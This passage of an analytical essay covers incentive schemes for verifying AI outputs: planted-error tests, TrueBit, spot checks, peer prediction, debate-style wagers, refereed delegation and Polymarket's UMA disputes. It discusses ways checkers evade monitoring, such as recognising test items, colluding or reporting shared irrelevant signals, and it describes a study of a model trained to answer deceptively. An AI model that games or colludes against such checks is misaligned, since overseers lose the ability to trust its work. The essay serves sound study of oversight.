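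Rahman proposes that Ann secretly take money from the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob doesn't know whether she took any, so he has to count. Rahman points out that similar tests are common. The US Transportation Security Administration, for example, shows airport baggage inspectors fake images of bombs on their screens.

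Rahman also answers the regress problem, in which every monitor needs another monitor. If a monitor found a shortcut whose results were indistinguishable from those of proper monitoring, whatever the workers did, its reports would still reveal which workers were shirking, so nobody would need to prevent it. Only detectable shortcuts need deterring, and suitable payments can deter them. For the same reason, it would do no harm if a checker found a cheaper method that gave the same verdicts on every kind of output.

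The argument is weaker for planted errors. In Rahman's main example, the fault is real because the employer secretly tells a worker to shirk. A planted error only imitates an AI system's mistakes, so a checker may use a shortcut that catches planted errors but misses real ones.

### A bonus and a fine

Suppose that honest checking costs a checker $1 per item and always gives the right verdict. The customer plants an error in 5% of the items, knows that another 5% are clean, and knows nothing about the other 90%. The checker earns a bonus B for each planted error it catches and pays a fine F for each known clean item it flags. Any flat fee is the same whatever the checker does. Per item, honest checking then earns

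0.05B − 1 more than passing everything, and

0.05F − 1 more than flagging everything.

The bonus and the fine must therefore each be at least $20, and slightly more to make the checker prefer honest work. The customer scores only a tenth of the verdicts, but a checker that cannot tell which tenth has to examine everything. The table shows the average results per item when both payments are $25.

| What the checker does | Bonus | Fine | Cost of effort | Net gain |
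|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every item | $1.25 | $0 | $1.00 | $0.25 |
| Passes everything | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Flags everything | $1.25 | $1.25 | $0 | $0 |
| Recognises the tests and passes everything else | $1.25 | $0 | $0 | $1.25 |

Honest checkers also make mistakes. If careful work catches 80% of planted errors and wrongly flags 2% of clean items, the minimum for both payments rises to about $26. A cheap partial check is a bigger problem. If careful work finds every planted error, but a quick skim costs 10 cents and finds 80% of them with no false alarms, the bonus has to reach $90 before careful work pays better. This is because the extra 90 cents of work earns bonuses only on the fifth of planted errors that the skim misses. Planting subtler errors would cost less than paying such a large bonus.

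Tests can be rarer if the payments are larger. If 1% of items contain planted errors and another 1% are known to be clean, the bonus and the fine must each be at least $100. But a checker that owes a large fine may close its account without paying, so the customer would have to hold a deposit. The customer could instead pay a second bonus, equal to the first, for each known clean item that the checker passes. This needs no fine, but it costs the customer $2 per item for $1 of effort.

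Paying for whole batches can reduce that cost. Bohren and Kravitz (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing*, consider workers who spend 0.02 worth of effort to view an image and decide whether it breaks a website's rules. A contract for single images has to pay them an average of 0.04. If they receive ten images at a time and lose all their pay for one wrong answer, the cost per image falls to just over 0.02. However, in their model a worker who looks at an image always classifies it correctly. A checker that is right on 95% of items would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

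### When the checker knows which items are tests

In the last row of the table, the checker can recognise the tests. It answers those correctly, ignores everything else and earns $1 more per item than an honest checker. A larger bonus doesn't help, because it raises both incomes equally. If the checker recognises only half of the tests, the others can still motivate it to check honestly, but the minimum bonus rises from $20 to $38. If it recognises 90% of them, the minimum is $182.

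Checkers may easily recognize a test. A planted error might differ in style from the surrounding text, or the customer might use the same test twice. A checker could also compare notes with others who have received the same document.

Collusion with the person who plants the errors has the same effect. On 1,000 items, the checker saves $1,000 of effort and can share that money with the informant. Rahman concedes that the contract does not prevent collusion. Changing the payments can remove a worker's reason to warn the monitor for free, but it cannot stop the monitor from buying the information. The auditors in Gujarat had no warning of the re-measurements.

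The customer may cheat too, by denying that an item was a test and keeping the bonus. Bohren and Kravitz find that when workers know the website can hide evidence in their favour, the employer's cost for the single-image contract rises from 0.04 to about 0.10. A customer could avoid this suspicion by giving a third party a sealed list of the tests beforehand, but both sides would then have to trust the third party to keep it secret.

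### Errors planted for AI reviewers

Researchers now use planted errors to test AI systems that review scientific papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues put 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included wrong numbers, faulty equations and misreported citations. Twelve systems reviewed both the altered papers and unaltered copies.

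The researchers' own system, Skepthical, caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given detailed instructions, caught 61% and 81%. Two small models trained for reviewing caught less than 3% in both fields, so either would have helped an author little more than the bogus checker. Zubeldia and colleagues had an interest in Skepthical's success, but they finalized its design before the astrophysics papers appeared and published the planted errors and the records of how they scored the reviews.

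Most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10% on the unaltered papers. This figure is less certain than the share of errors caught, because an unaltered paper may contain real mistakes, so the researchers had to decide which flags were justified. They used language models, computer algebra and short programs to do this. *To Err Is Human* (2025) planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to find out how many its checker caught. In a separate test, people reviewed 316 of the checker's flags on 60 published papers to find out how many were right.

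Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy to distinguish the systems, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information. The best system, GPT-5.5, then caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. One of these was a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure they used.

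Price was a poor guide to quality. Refine.ink, a commercial service, caught 57 errors at about $50 per paper, while GPT-5.5 caught 71 at about 30 cents. Refine.ink did find the most errors that every other system missed. But Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments, so some may have scored well just by commenting more.

Litvak warns that planted errors may not resemble the ones scientists make, and that publishing a test spoils it for later use. The results also show only how each system performed for a researcher on one occasion. A service that switched to a cheaper model the next day would keep its score. A customer who wants to know how a service performs for ordinary clients would have to submit new planted errors through an ordinary account.

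### The verifier's dilemma

Someone has to plant the errors, and a blockchain system called TrueBit tried to do this without trusting any person. It addressed a problem that Loi Luu, Jason Teutsch and colleagues described in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015). Truebit, the company Teutsch founded, says the paper challenged the assumption that participants in such networks are honest, arguing that they may instead be rational and have no reason to check other people's work.

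On the early Ethereum network, computers called miners raced to add the next block of transactions and earn a reward. They were also supposed to check the blocks that others added, but they received nothing for it, as Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*. Miners faced a "verifier's dilemma" because checking a complicated block lost them time in the race, but if they skipped the check, they might build on an invalid block and lose the reward. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame this dilemma for an incident in July 2015 that temporarily derailed the Bitcoin network.

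TrueBit, proposed by Teutsch and Reitwießner, deliberately creates mistakes for checkers to find. About once in every thousand tasks, the system forces whoever performs the computation to submit a wrong answer, and a checker who reports it wins a large jackpot. Teutsch and Reitwießner first consider two simpler remedies. Paying people to check gives them no reason to check properly. Paying them only for the mistakes they find works only if they expect to find some, and there will soon be very few if the checks deter cheating.

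The forced errors have to be unpredictable, and TrueBit arranges this in four steps:

1. The person doing the task chooses some random digits and commits to them without revealing them.
2. That person then commits to a right answer and a wrong one.
3. The blockchain produces its next block. Together with the secret digits, this determines whether the error is forced, so only the person doing the task knows.
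4. Checkers decide whether to challenge the answer before they see the digits. If the error was forced, the customer still receives the right answer.

If one task in a thousand is a test, a checker who spends $1 per task needs an average jackpot of at least $1,000 to break even. In practice the checker would need more, because the person doing the task knows about the forced error and can also claim the jackpot. If k claimants claim a jackpot of J, each receives J/2^(k−1). Two claimants get half each and three get a quarter each, so nobody gains by using false accounts to claim more than once. If the person doing the task always claims a share, an independent checker needs a jackpot of $2,000. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation to fund the checks.

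The sharing rule also lets an attacker drive checkers away. Someone who claims a jackpot a hundred times reduces each share almost to nothing, and honest checkers who expect to earn nothing may leave. The attacker can then submit a false result. As a proposed defence, checkers would choose tasks at random and leave only when their average income no longer covers their costs. With an average of five honest checkers per task, the chance that at least one examines a given answer is above 99%. A later proposal, *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018), would drop the forced errors and the jackpot and have several people solve each task instead.

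TrueBit removes the need for a trusted party to plant errors, but only for computations that anyone can repeat exactly. A program can produce a wrong sum on demand and later prove it wrong. Nobody has a similar procedure for producing a subtly misleading summary of a medical study, so for most AI outputs a person or another AI system would have to write the errors and keep them secret.

### A few trusted checks in a hostile crowd

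A customer can also spot-check verdicts after checkers have given them, using a trusted re-check of a small random sample. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that a fixed number of spot checks can be enough to pick out good items from a crowd's ratings, however large the crowd is and even if most of it is hostile.

In their model, n raters each score a random selection of n items, such as AI outputs. A fraction α of the raters is reliable. The others may lie, work together and know everything about how the reliable ones behave. A manager wants to find the best fraction β of the items and accepts an average quality up to ε below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the manager succeeds with a probability of 99% given

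1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings from each rater and 1/(βε²) trusted checks.

Neither number depends on n. If 40% of the raters are reliable and the manager wants the best half of the items, with a tolerance of 0.2, the formulas give a manageable 50 or so trusted checks but nearly 20,000 ratings from each rater. Halving the tolerance raises these numbers to 200 and more than 300,000. Steinhardt and colleagues think that fewer ratings would probably be enough, whereas the number of trusted checks is close to the minimum. The guarantee as it stands is of little use for a crowd with only a few thousand items.

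The method relies on agreement among the reliable raters. Two raters will rarely have scored the same items, so an algorithm first uses all the ratings to estimate which items each rater would rank highest. Reliable raters should have similar lists. If they make up 40% of the crowd, there can be at most two separate groups of that size, and the manager uses the trusted checks to identify the reliable one.

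Without these checks, a hostile majority could copy the reliable raters' behaviour but apply it to the wrong items. If reliable raters praised items 1 to 3, the majority could praise items 4 to 6 just as consistently. Nobody could tell from the ratings alone which group to believe, much as no symmetric rule could distinguish the real network from its copy in Cheng and Friedman's proof.

The reliable raters may be harsh or lenient, as long as they would rank the items in roughly the same order as the manager. They must also make their errors independently. Human strangers may come close to this, but twenty checkers running the same language model would not. The procedure depends on the manager's judgement, so a manager who cannot tell good outputs from bad needs someone else to do the trusted checks.

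### Paying checkers to agree

Trusted checks are expensive, so economists have looked for ways to do without them. Peer prediction pays each rater according to how their reports compare with other raters' reports on the same items. If everyone else is honest, the best way to match them is often to be honest too.

The simplest version pays two checkers whenever they agree, so they can both say "correct" every time and collect the money without checking anything. A better version corrects for chance agreement. It measures how often the two agree on the same item, subtracts how often one's verdict on an item matches the other's verdict on a different item, and pays, say, $10 times the difference. Suppose half of the items are wrong, and honest checking costs $1 per item and gives the right verdict 90% of the time.

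| What both checkers do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Pay per item | Pay minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check honestly | 82% | 50% | $3.20 | $2.20 |
| Always say "correct" | 100% | 100% | $0 | $0 |
| Say "wrong" if the title begins with A to M (half of the titles) | 100% | 50% | $5.00 | $5.00 |

The correction removes the profit from always saying "correct", but the two checkers can still earn more than twice as much by following the rule about titles as by working honestly. The rule has nothing to do with quality, and both can follow it perfectly at no cost.

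In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) study payment rules that use only the raters' reports and require no prior knowledge of how the raters' observations are related. They prove that no such rule can distinguish the information it is supposed to collect from some other signal that the raters share. When careful observation takes effort, there is always some situation in which all the raters would earn more by reporting an irrelevant signal. Raters will not necessarily find and use that signal. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction, and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

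Gao and colleagues then compare two ways of using spot checks. In the first, raters earn more for agreeing with a trusted evaluator when there is a spot check, and otherwise receive a fixed amount. In the second, peer prediction determines their pay when there is no spot check. The second needs at least as many spot checks as the first, although it seems to use more information, when raters could all earn more under peer prediction alone by reporting a shared irrelevant signal than by reporting the truth, even if finding the truth took no effort. Under natural assumptions, Gao and colleagues showed that this was true of every general-purpose peer-prediction method they knew of.

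The example in the table meets this condition. Let p be the share of verdicts that a perfectly accurate evaluator re-checks, with the same $10 formula for agreement with the evaluator. An honest checker then earns an average of $4 per spot check, and one who follows the titles earns nothing. With fixed pay for the rest, honest work is the better choice if

4p ≥ 1,

so 25% of verdicts need a spot check. With peer prediction for the rest, honest work pays everyone better than the title rule only if

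4p + 3.2(1 − p) − 1 ≥ 5(1 − p),

which requires about 48%. If the payments were ten times as large, the first figure would fall to 2.5%, but the second only to about 33%, because the reward for following the titles would grow as well.

The comparison counts only trusted checks and ignores the cost of the payments. It therefore suits rewards such as school grades or website points better than real money paid by a customer. Gao and colleagues report that, in their experience, fixed rewards with spot checks worked well over three years in a large university class where students graded one another's work.

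Bohren and Kravitz find instead that comparing workers with one another often costs an employer less than adding images with known answers. Their contract works if each worker expects the others to look at the images, but it can also reward a shared shortcut. In their example, 5% of the images break the rules, and matching reports of a violation earn much more than matching approvals. If workers all used file names to pick the same one image in twenty to report, they would earn the same 0.04 per image as honest workers and avoid the effort of looking, valued at 0.02. This may be hard for strangers on a large online labour market to arrange, but it would be easier for a few checking companies that meet in the same market every day.

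### Agreement among language models

Gaia is a network of independently owned computers that run AI models for the public. An owner may promise to run one model and secretly run a cheaper one, and Gaia plans to catch this by comparing the computers' answers. In *Trust, but Verify*, Yuan, Snewin and colleagues (2025) propose asking all the computers in a group the same questions and looking for the ones whose answers differ from the rest. The method assumes that most owners in the group are honest, because if most had switched to the cheaper model, the honest ones would look like the cheats.

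Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model can be identified from its answers. They asked three models 20 factual questions, 25 times each, and turned every answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two models' average answers was 32 to 65 times the typical variation within one model.

Those ratios exaggerate the difference because they compare a distance between models totaled over all 1,536 numbers with the average variation per number. Using totals for both lowers the ratios to between about 0.8 and 1.7. That may still be enough to identify a model from many answers, but a single answer is probably much weaker evidence than the published ratios suggest. The experiment also did not include owners who tried to avoid detection, for instance by using the promised model only for questions that looked like tests.

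The method checks which model is running, not whether its answers are right. The question of who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* produced the largest difference in the experiment, probably because the models worded their answers differently. A group that agreed on a false answer would pass. Owners also have to trust the checkers that ask the questions. Under the proposal, Gaia's governing organisation would approve these checkers.

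*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to judge the answers themselves. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely another model's answer is, first without seeing the answer being scored and then after seeing it. If the estimate rises from 10% to 40%, the score is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. An informative answer should help the expert predict what other models will say, including their mistakes, more than a misleading one would.

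Researchers trained a model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the expert model used in the scoring was about a sixtieth of its size. Asking a small model to judge the answers directly worked less well. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times as large as the judge, its scores were worse than random guesses at telling honest models from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than 100 times.

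This is encouraging for customers who have only a weak checker to judge a strong one. But the proofs cover a model that deceives on its own, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion to further research. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) makes another strong assumption, that the models' reports are independent once the truth is fixed, on the grounds that each model runs separately. Separate runs prevent the models from copying one another's answers, but the models can still share mistakes learned from similar data.

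## Calling a judge only when checkers disagree

A customer who hires two checkers can call a trusted judge only when they disagree. If they give the same verdict on 95 of 100 outputs, the judge has five to examine. Even those five may take more time or knowledge than the judge has, so researchers have looked for ways to narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it quickly.

### Alice and Bob bet on Judy

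Paul Christiano proposed one such scheme in 2014 and republished it as *Of arguments and wagers* (2020). In his example, Alice argues that a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty at a reasonable cost, and Bob disagrees. Both want to convince Judy, who has much less time and knows less about the subject. She asks them to bet $100 on what she would conclude if she heard the whole argument. If either refuses, she can treat the case as settled without hearing it.

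The odds they will accept tell Judy more than a simple yes or no. Suppose each would risk $200 to win $100, which makes sense only for someone who expects to win at least two times in three. They can't both be right, and Judy can profit by taking both bets. The loser pays her $200, she pays the winner $100, and she keeps $100 whatever she decides. In general, if Alice bets as though her chance of winning were a, Bob bets as though his were b, and the winner collects a total of S, Judy keeps

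(a + b − 1) × S.

Judy raises the stakes until either Alice and Bob settle on nearly the same odds, which gives her an estimate of what she would have concluded, or her profit covers her time and she hears the case. If her time is worth $100 and Alice and Bob are each 60% confident in their opposing answers, S has to reach $500. If they are each only 51% confident, it has to reach $5,000, so Judy will rarely hear cases over small differences of opinion. Since she collects the profit, Alice and Bob also have a reason to resolve the dispute themselves, for instance by doing more research or consulting an expert.

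### From a continent to a hill

Judy may still face a long and technical argument, so Christiano lets Alice and Bob bet on parts of it too. If they summarise a study differently, for example, they can bet on which summary Judy would find more helpful. She again steps in only if the bets pay for her time. Any claim in that smaller dispute can lead to another bet. Judy may use what she has learned along the way, but she interprets each claim as she would have at the start. If Bob told her that an algorithm was "efficient", he can't win by explaining later that experts use the word in a technical sense.

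In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob are experts on the number of trees in North America, and Judy knows nothing about it. Suppose Bob gives a false total to mislead her. He and Alice split the total into Canada, the United States and Mexico, and Alice challenges his figure for the United States. They split that into east and west of the Mississippi, and so on, until they disagree about the trees on a single hill, which Judy can settle easily. The three countries cover about 22 million square kilometres, so 25 halvings would leave a patch smaller than one square kilometre. Bob can foresee this, so he has little reason to bet much on the lie. If both are honest but have different evidence, they will bet less confidently, and may split the question by method of estimation instead of by place.

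For long arguments, Christiano replaces dollars with "attention points", each representing perhaps a minute of Judy's time. She hands out as many as she is willing to spend, and anyone who runs out can make no more claims. Over N similar bets, luck typically moves a player's total by √N times the stake, so no single bet should risk more than 1/√N of the pool. With 600 points and 100 claims, each bet could be as large as 60 points, so the claims could represent 6,000 minutes of checking even though Judy has agreed to spend only 600.

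On the forum LessWrong, a reader called cousin_it objected that the odds would partly reflect which of the two was richer and could afford more risk. Christiano replied that the scheme works as long as one of them is willing to risk as much as Judy's time is worth. If neither is, Judy has to risk some of her own time by giving them a budget of minutes to bet. Another reader, lionhearted, would not offer 80:1 even when 99% sure, because anyone willing to take the other side might have spotted a mistake. Christiano did not respond to this point. Such caution could keep real disputes from reaching Judy. If two people are each 60% confident of being right but bet as though they were 50% confident, their bets never generate a profit to pay for a hearing.

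The most serious objection for a customer of checkers, also from cousin_it, is that Alice and Bob could cooperate to mislead Judy, at least on questions with more than two answers. Christiano conceded that the scheme works only if one of the experts argues for the truth, and that it fails even on a yes-or-no question if both want the same wrong answer. Christiano is counting on enough experts wanting to argue for the truth "because it is the truth".

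### Finding the first wrong step

A computation already consists of small steps, so two services that disagree about its result don't need bets to break it down. In 2011, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum used this fact to design refereed delegation, in which a customer gives the same program to two services and calls a referee only if their results differ.

Suppose two services add up eight invoices and report totals of $910 and $1,010. The referee asks for their running totals after four invoices, and both say $400, so the error comes later. After six invoices they say $640 and $740, and after five they both say $520, so they disagree about the sixth invoice. The referee looks it up, finds it was for $120, and knows $640 was right.

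Each question halves the range of steps where the error could be, so twenty questions are enough for a program of about a million steps (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). The referee then reruns the one step that remains. Each time, the services send only a hash of their computers' memory, a short digital fingerprint that they can't later match to different contents. A dishonest service can make up hashes, but if it starts with the right data and ends with the wrong result, it must misreport at least one step.

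*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by employees of the AI computing company Gensyn, adapts the method to machine learning. A trained model can fill many gigabytes, and even one step of its training may be too much for the referee. Verde therefore narrows the dispute first to one training step and then to a single operation within it, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model.

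Verde also splits the disputed stretch of training into many parts each round instead of halving it. Each service might save 20 checkpoints during training and send all their fingerprints at once. The referee finds the first one that differs, and the services rerun the stretch just before it with 20 finer checkpoints. The reruns add at most about 5.3% to the original work (1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 and so on). For a model with 8 billion parameters, the checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes.

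A harder problem is that honest services can get different results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Different graphics chips add numbers in different orders, which could make an honest service look like a cheat. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that forces every chip to use the same order. The table shows how much longer the models took with RepOps than with standard software.

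| Model | Chip | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The customer also pays for the work twice. Running the 1-billion-parameter model on two A100 chips therefore costs about 3.2 times as much as an unchecked run on one, and training it on two T4 chips costs about 9.5 times as much. A cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly costs far more, at least 10,000 times as much as running the program. However, RepOps worked only on single chips and with one number format, while companies train large models on many chips at once.

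### When nobody honest is in the room

Refereed delegation guarantees the right result if at least one service is honest, however many others lie. With two colluding services and one honest one, a majority vote would choose the false result, but the referee would reject it. The guarantee disappears if every service is dishonest. Services that report different false results will expose one another until one is left, and the referee will accept that one's result. Services that agree on a false result in advance never face the referee, who is called only when results differ. If honest work costs each of two services $1,000, they can save a combined $2,000 by inventing the same output.

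Hiring more services helps only if they are independent. If each of two services has a separate 10% chance of being dishonest, both will be dishonest 1% of the time. But if both rent computers from the same data centre, and there is a 10% chance that someone has tampered with it, both can fail together 10% of the time. Arun and colleagues name shared data centres as a risk. They add that services would need to be paid for taking part in disputes as well as for the original work.

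The referee can confirm that a service ran the agreed program, but not that the output is true. If a language model invents a court case, two honest services running that model will both report it. To settle questions of fact, the referee needs some ground truth to consult. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) consider a researcher who wants to know which of two AI models better predicts how proteins interact, when testing a single prediction takes a costly laboratory experiment. Two rival advisers, one of them honest, report what each model predicts for a sample of proteins and what the experiments show. If the advisers disagree about any of these values, the researcher checks one disputed value and believes whichever adviser was right about it.

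The researcher needs at most one experiment, but the advisers need more. Suppose the researcher accepts a model whose error rate is at most 1.1 times the better model's, plus one percentage point. Ignoring constants, the advisers would run both models on about 10,000 proteins and do about 100 experiments. A customer could choose between two citation checkers in the same way, by looking up one disputed case.

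Many disputes can't be settled by looking up a value. In June 2026, bettors on the website Polymarket were arguing over whether an interim agreement with Iran met the terms of a bet on a "permanent" peace deal (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Splitting the question into smaller ones doesn't help if people agree on what every clause of the agreement says but disagree about what "permanent" means.

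### How Polymarket settles a disputed bet

Polymarket lets people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Its staff decided disputed outcomes until early 2022, when it settled a case with an American regulator and handed the task to a service called UMA. The change supported its argument that it was an offshore platform outside US rules. This history comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation that appeared in Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*.

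UMA, like Judy, steps in only when people disagree. Somebody proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, typically $750. If nobody objects within a set period, the outcome stands. If somebody does, owners of UMA's tokens may vote, and their votes are weighted by the number of tokens they have staked, or locked into the voting system. According to UMA, voters used about 23 million tokens in a typical vote in September 2025, and an outcome needed 65% of them to win. Voters on the losing side forfeit 0.1% of their stake per vote, which UMA gives to those on the winning side.

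This penalty depends on how others vote, as in peer prediction, and not on the facts. UMA says it leads voters to the truth because they will expect others to choose the best-supported answer. But a small voter who thinks the largest holders are about to choose the wrong answer will save money by voting with them.

### The Ukraine minerals vote

In March 2025, Polymarket had a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. Between 24 and 25 March, the probability implied by the price of a "yes" share rose from 9% to 100%, and UMA's voters settled the bet as "yes". Neither government had announced a deal, according to *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025).

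Many users suspected that a large token holder had manipulated the vote. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* cites a report that one person used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) instead names a single account, BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million tokens and was among the five largest voters.

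A quarter of the votes could not have decided the matter alone. If the 65% threshold already applied, voters with at least another 40% must have agreed. Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a user called Tenadome, who denied that there was any manipulator. Tenadome said the large holders who vote in every dispute ignored a clarification from Polymarket so that they could collect their rewards and avoid the penalty.

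A one-off attack for profit looks unlikely given the sums involved. CoinDesk reported that the biggest winner made just over $55,000, while BornTooLate.eth's tokens would have cost more than $2 million. A 3% fall in the token's price would have cost the account's owner more than the biggest winner gained. But the owner had started buying over a year earlier and still held the tokens afterwards, so the $2 million was not the price of this one vote. One person could also have won more than $55,000 by using several accounts.

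Polymarket called the result "unprecedented" and admitted that it had come too soon and contradicted the company's own clarification. It refused to refund the losers, saying this was not a "market failure". UMA said the two companies were reviewing the case and working on improvements, while some of its supporters insisted the system had worked as intended.

### When corrupting a vote pays

UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) says that the price of truth is "exactly the cost of corruption". That cost depends on how many tokens an attacker has to buy and what happens to their price afterwards. Let V be the number of voting tokens, q the share needed to win and P the price of a token. An attacker who buys enough tokens from existing voters pays qVP. If the price then falls by a fraction d, the attacker can sell the tokens again and lose only that fraction. With G as the gain from a false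 outcome, corruption pays if

G > d × q × V × P.

UMA's figures from September 2025 imply a price of about $1.40, so the tokens would cost 0.65 × 23 million × $1.40, or about $21 million. Hart Lambur, UMA's chief executive, told DL News that a manipulated system would make the token worthless. In that case d is 1 and the attacker loses the full $21 million. But the token was still worth about $1.40 six months after the minerals vote, so one widely criticised outcome may not destroy its value. If the price fell by only 20%, the attack would cost about $4 million.

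Buying from people who don't normally vote is more expensive, because it adds to the total number of votes. To outvote 23 million opposing tokens, an attacker would need about 43 million new ones, which would cost $60 million even if buying them didn't raise the price. But a large holder who already has allies among the voters may not need to buy any.

The possible gain is harder to estimate. Someone who controls the vote can decide every open dispute, so UMA adds up what an attacker could win from all the contracts that rely on it. Its rule is that the voting tokens must be worth more than twice this total, so that 51% of them would cost more than the attacker could win. CryptoSlate reported that at the time of the minerals vote, 51% of all UMA tokens was worth $63 million, while Polymarket held $120 million of its users' money. If an attacker could have taken all of that money, the rule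 would have required the tokens to be worth over $240 million, about twice their actual value. No attacker could realistically have won every bet on the site at once, but control would have cost less than $63 million because many tokens are never used to vote.

Single disputes have since involved much more money. The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket* describes a $242 million bet on whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit, and the Iran market reached $345 million. Figures like these usually count every trade, including repeat trades of the same shares, so an attacker could have won only part of these amounts.

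An attacker may also be able to bribe voters for far less than their tokens are worth, as UMA's *Known Issues* acknowledges. For example, a voter with 1,000 tokens, worth $1,400, might be offered $3 for a false vote. The table leaves out penalties for not voting and assumes that honest voters only just reach 65% when they win.

| Outcome of the vote | Voter takes the bribe | Voter is honest |
|---|---|---|
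| False, and the tokens become worthless | $3.00 | $0 |
| Honest | $1,401.60 | $1,400.75 |

A voter whose vote won't affect the outcome does better by taking the bribe in both cases. Bribing the holders of 15 million tokens at this rate would cost $45,000 instead of $21 million, although together the holders would lose far more than they gained. The largest holders know that their votes matter and have the most to lose, so they would probably demand much more. As a defence, UMA suggests raising the reward for honest votes above any bribe, but this works only if voters learn of the bribe in time.

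UMA also warns that it can't measure the total someone could gain by corrupting its votes, because people can make contracts elsewhere that depend on those votes without registering them. The same would be true if token holders settled disputes between AI checkers. A verdict might cost $1, but if a verdict of "correct" released a $5 million payment to a software supplier, the supplier could gain up to that amount by corrupting the vote.

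### Voters with money on the outcome

Someone who already owns tokens can vote for their own bet without paying a bribe. The Wall Street Journal's analysis linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes over the past year, nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest accounts held over half the votes. UMA correctly argued in September 2025 that no single voter could control the result, since the largest had staked only 2.07 million tokens. That is still 9% of a typical vote, and a few holders of that size could decide many disputes together.

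These figures show conflicts of interest, not how often voters acted on them. James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. A voter known as Scout, who admitted betting on disputes while voting on them, argued that people with no money at stake spend "five minutes max" on research. Scout may be partly right, since reading the rules of an obscure bet is tedious, but bettors benefit most from research that supports their own side.

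After the minerals vote, in May 2025, UMA began showing Polymarket's clarifications inside the voting app, which made them harder to miss. Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to let only people with a good record propose outcomes. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. But as UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) explains, the restriction leaves the dispute process open, so it doesn't make the vote harder to corrupt. The fall in disputes also didn't last. By May 2026, more than 1,150 bets had been disputed that year, more than in all of 2025, though Polymarket said that only 0.2% of its contracts went to a vote.

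The vote by UMA's voters isn't always final. According to Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket and UMA*, Polymarket can refund the losing side or show a different outcome on its website, but it now does this less often and relies more on clarifications before or during a dispute. Bettors therefore have to trust Polymarket's reading of its own rules as well as the vote.

In October 2026, Polymarket began testing new software that can take outcomes from UMA, Chainlink (which supplies data to blockchains) or other sources. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) gives 2 November as the tentative date for moving new markets to it. UMA has built a contract to connect its votes to the new system, which OpenZeppelin has audited. A data feed can settle a bet on the price of bitcoin without a vote, but not a bet on whether a peace agreement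 is permanent.

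## Licensing and accrediting AI verifiers

A government can try to end the regress of verifiers checking verifiers by deciding who may do the work. It can license verifiers itself, as it licenses doctors, or rely on an accreditor to recognise the competent and independent ones. Customers would then have to trust one authority instead of judging every verifier themselves. Certificates for companies that manage AI responsibly already work this way, and American lawmakers are building similar systems for the most powerful AI models.

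### A certificate and the bodies behind it

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for the risks and how it assesses them. In January 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had a certificate for meeting this standard. Several bodies stand behind the certificate:

1. Schellman, a private certification body, audited Anthropic's management system and issued the certificate.
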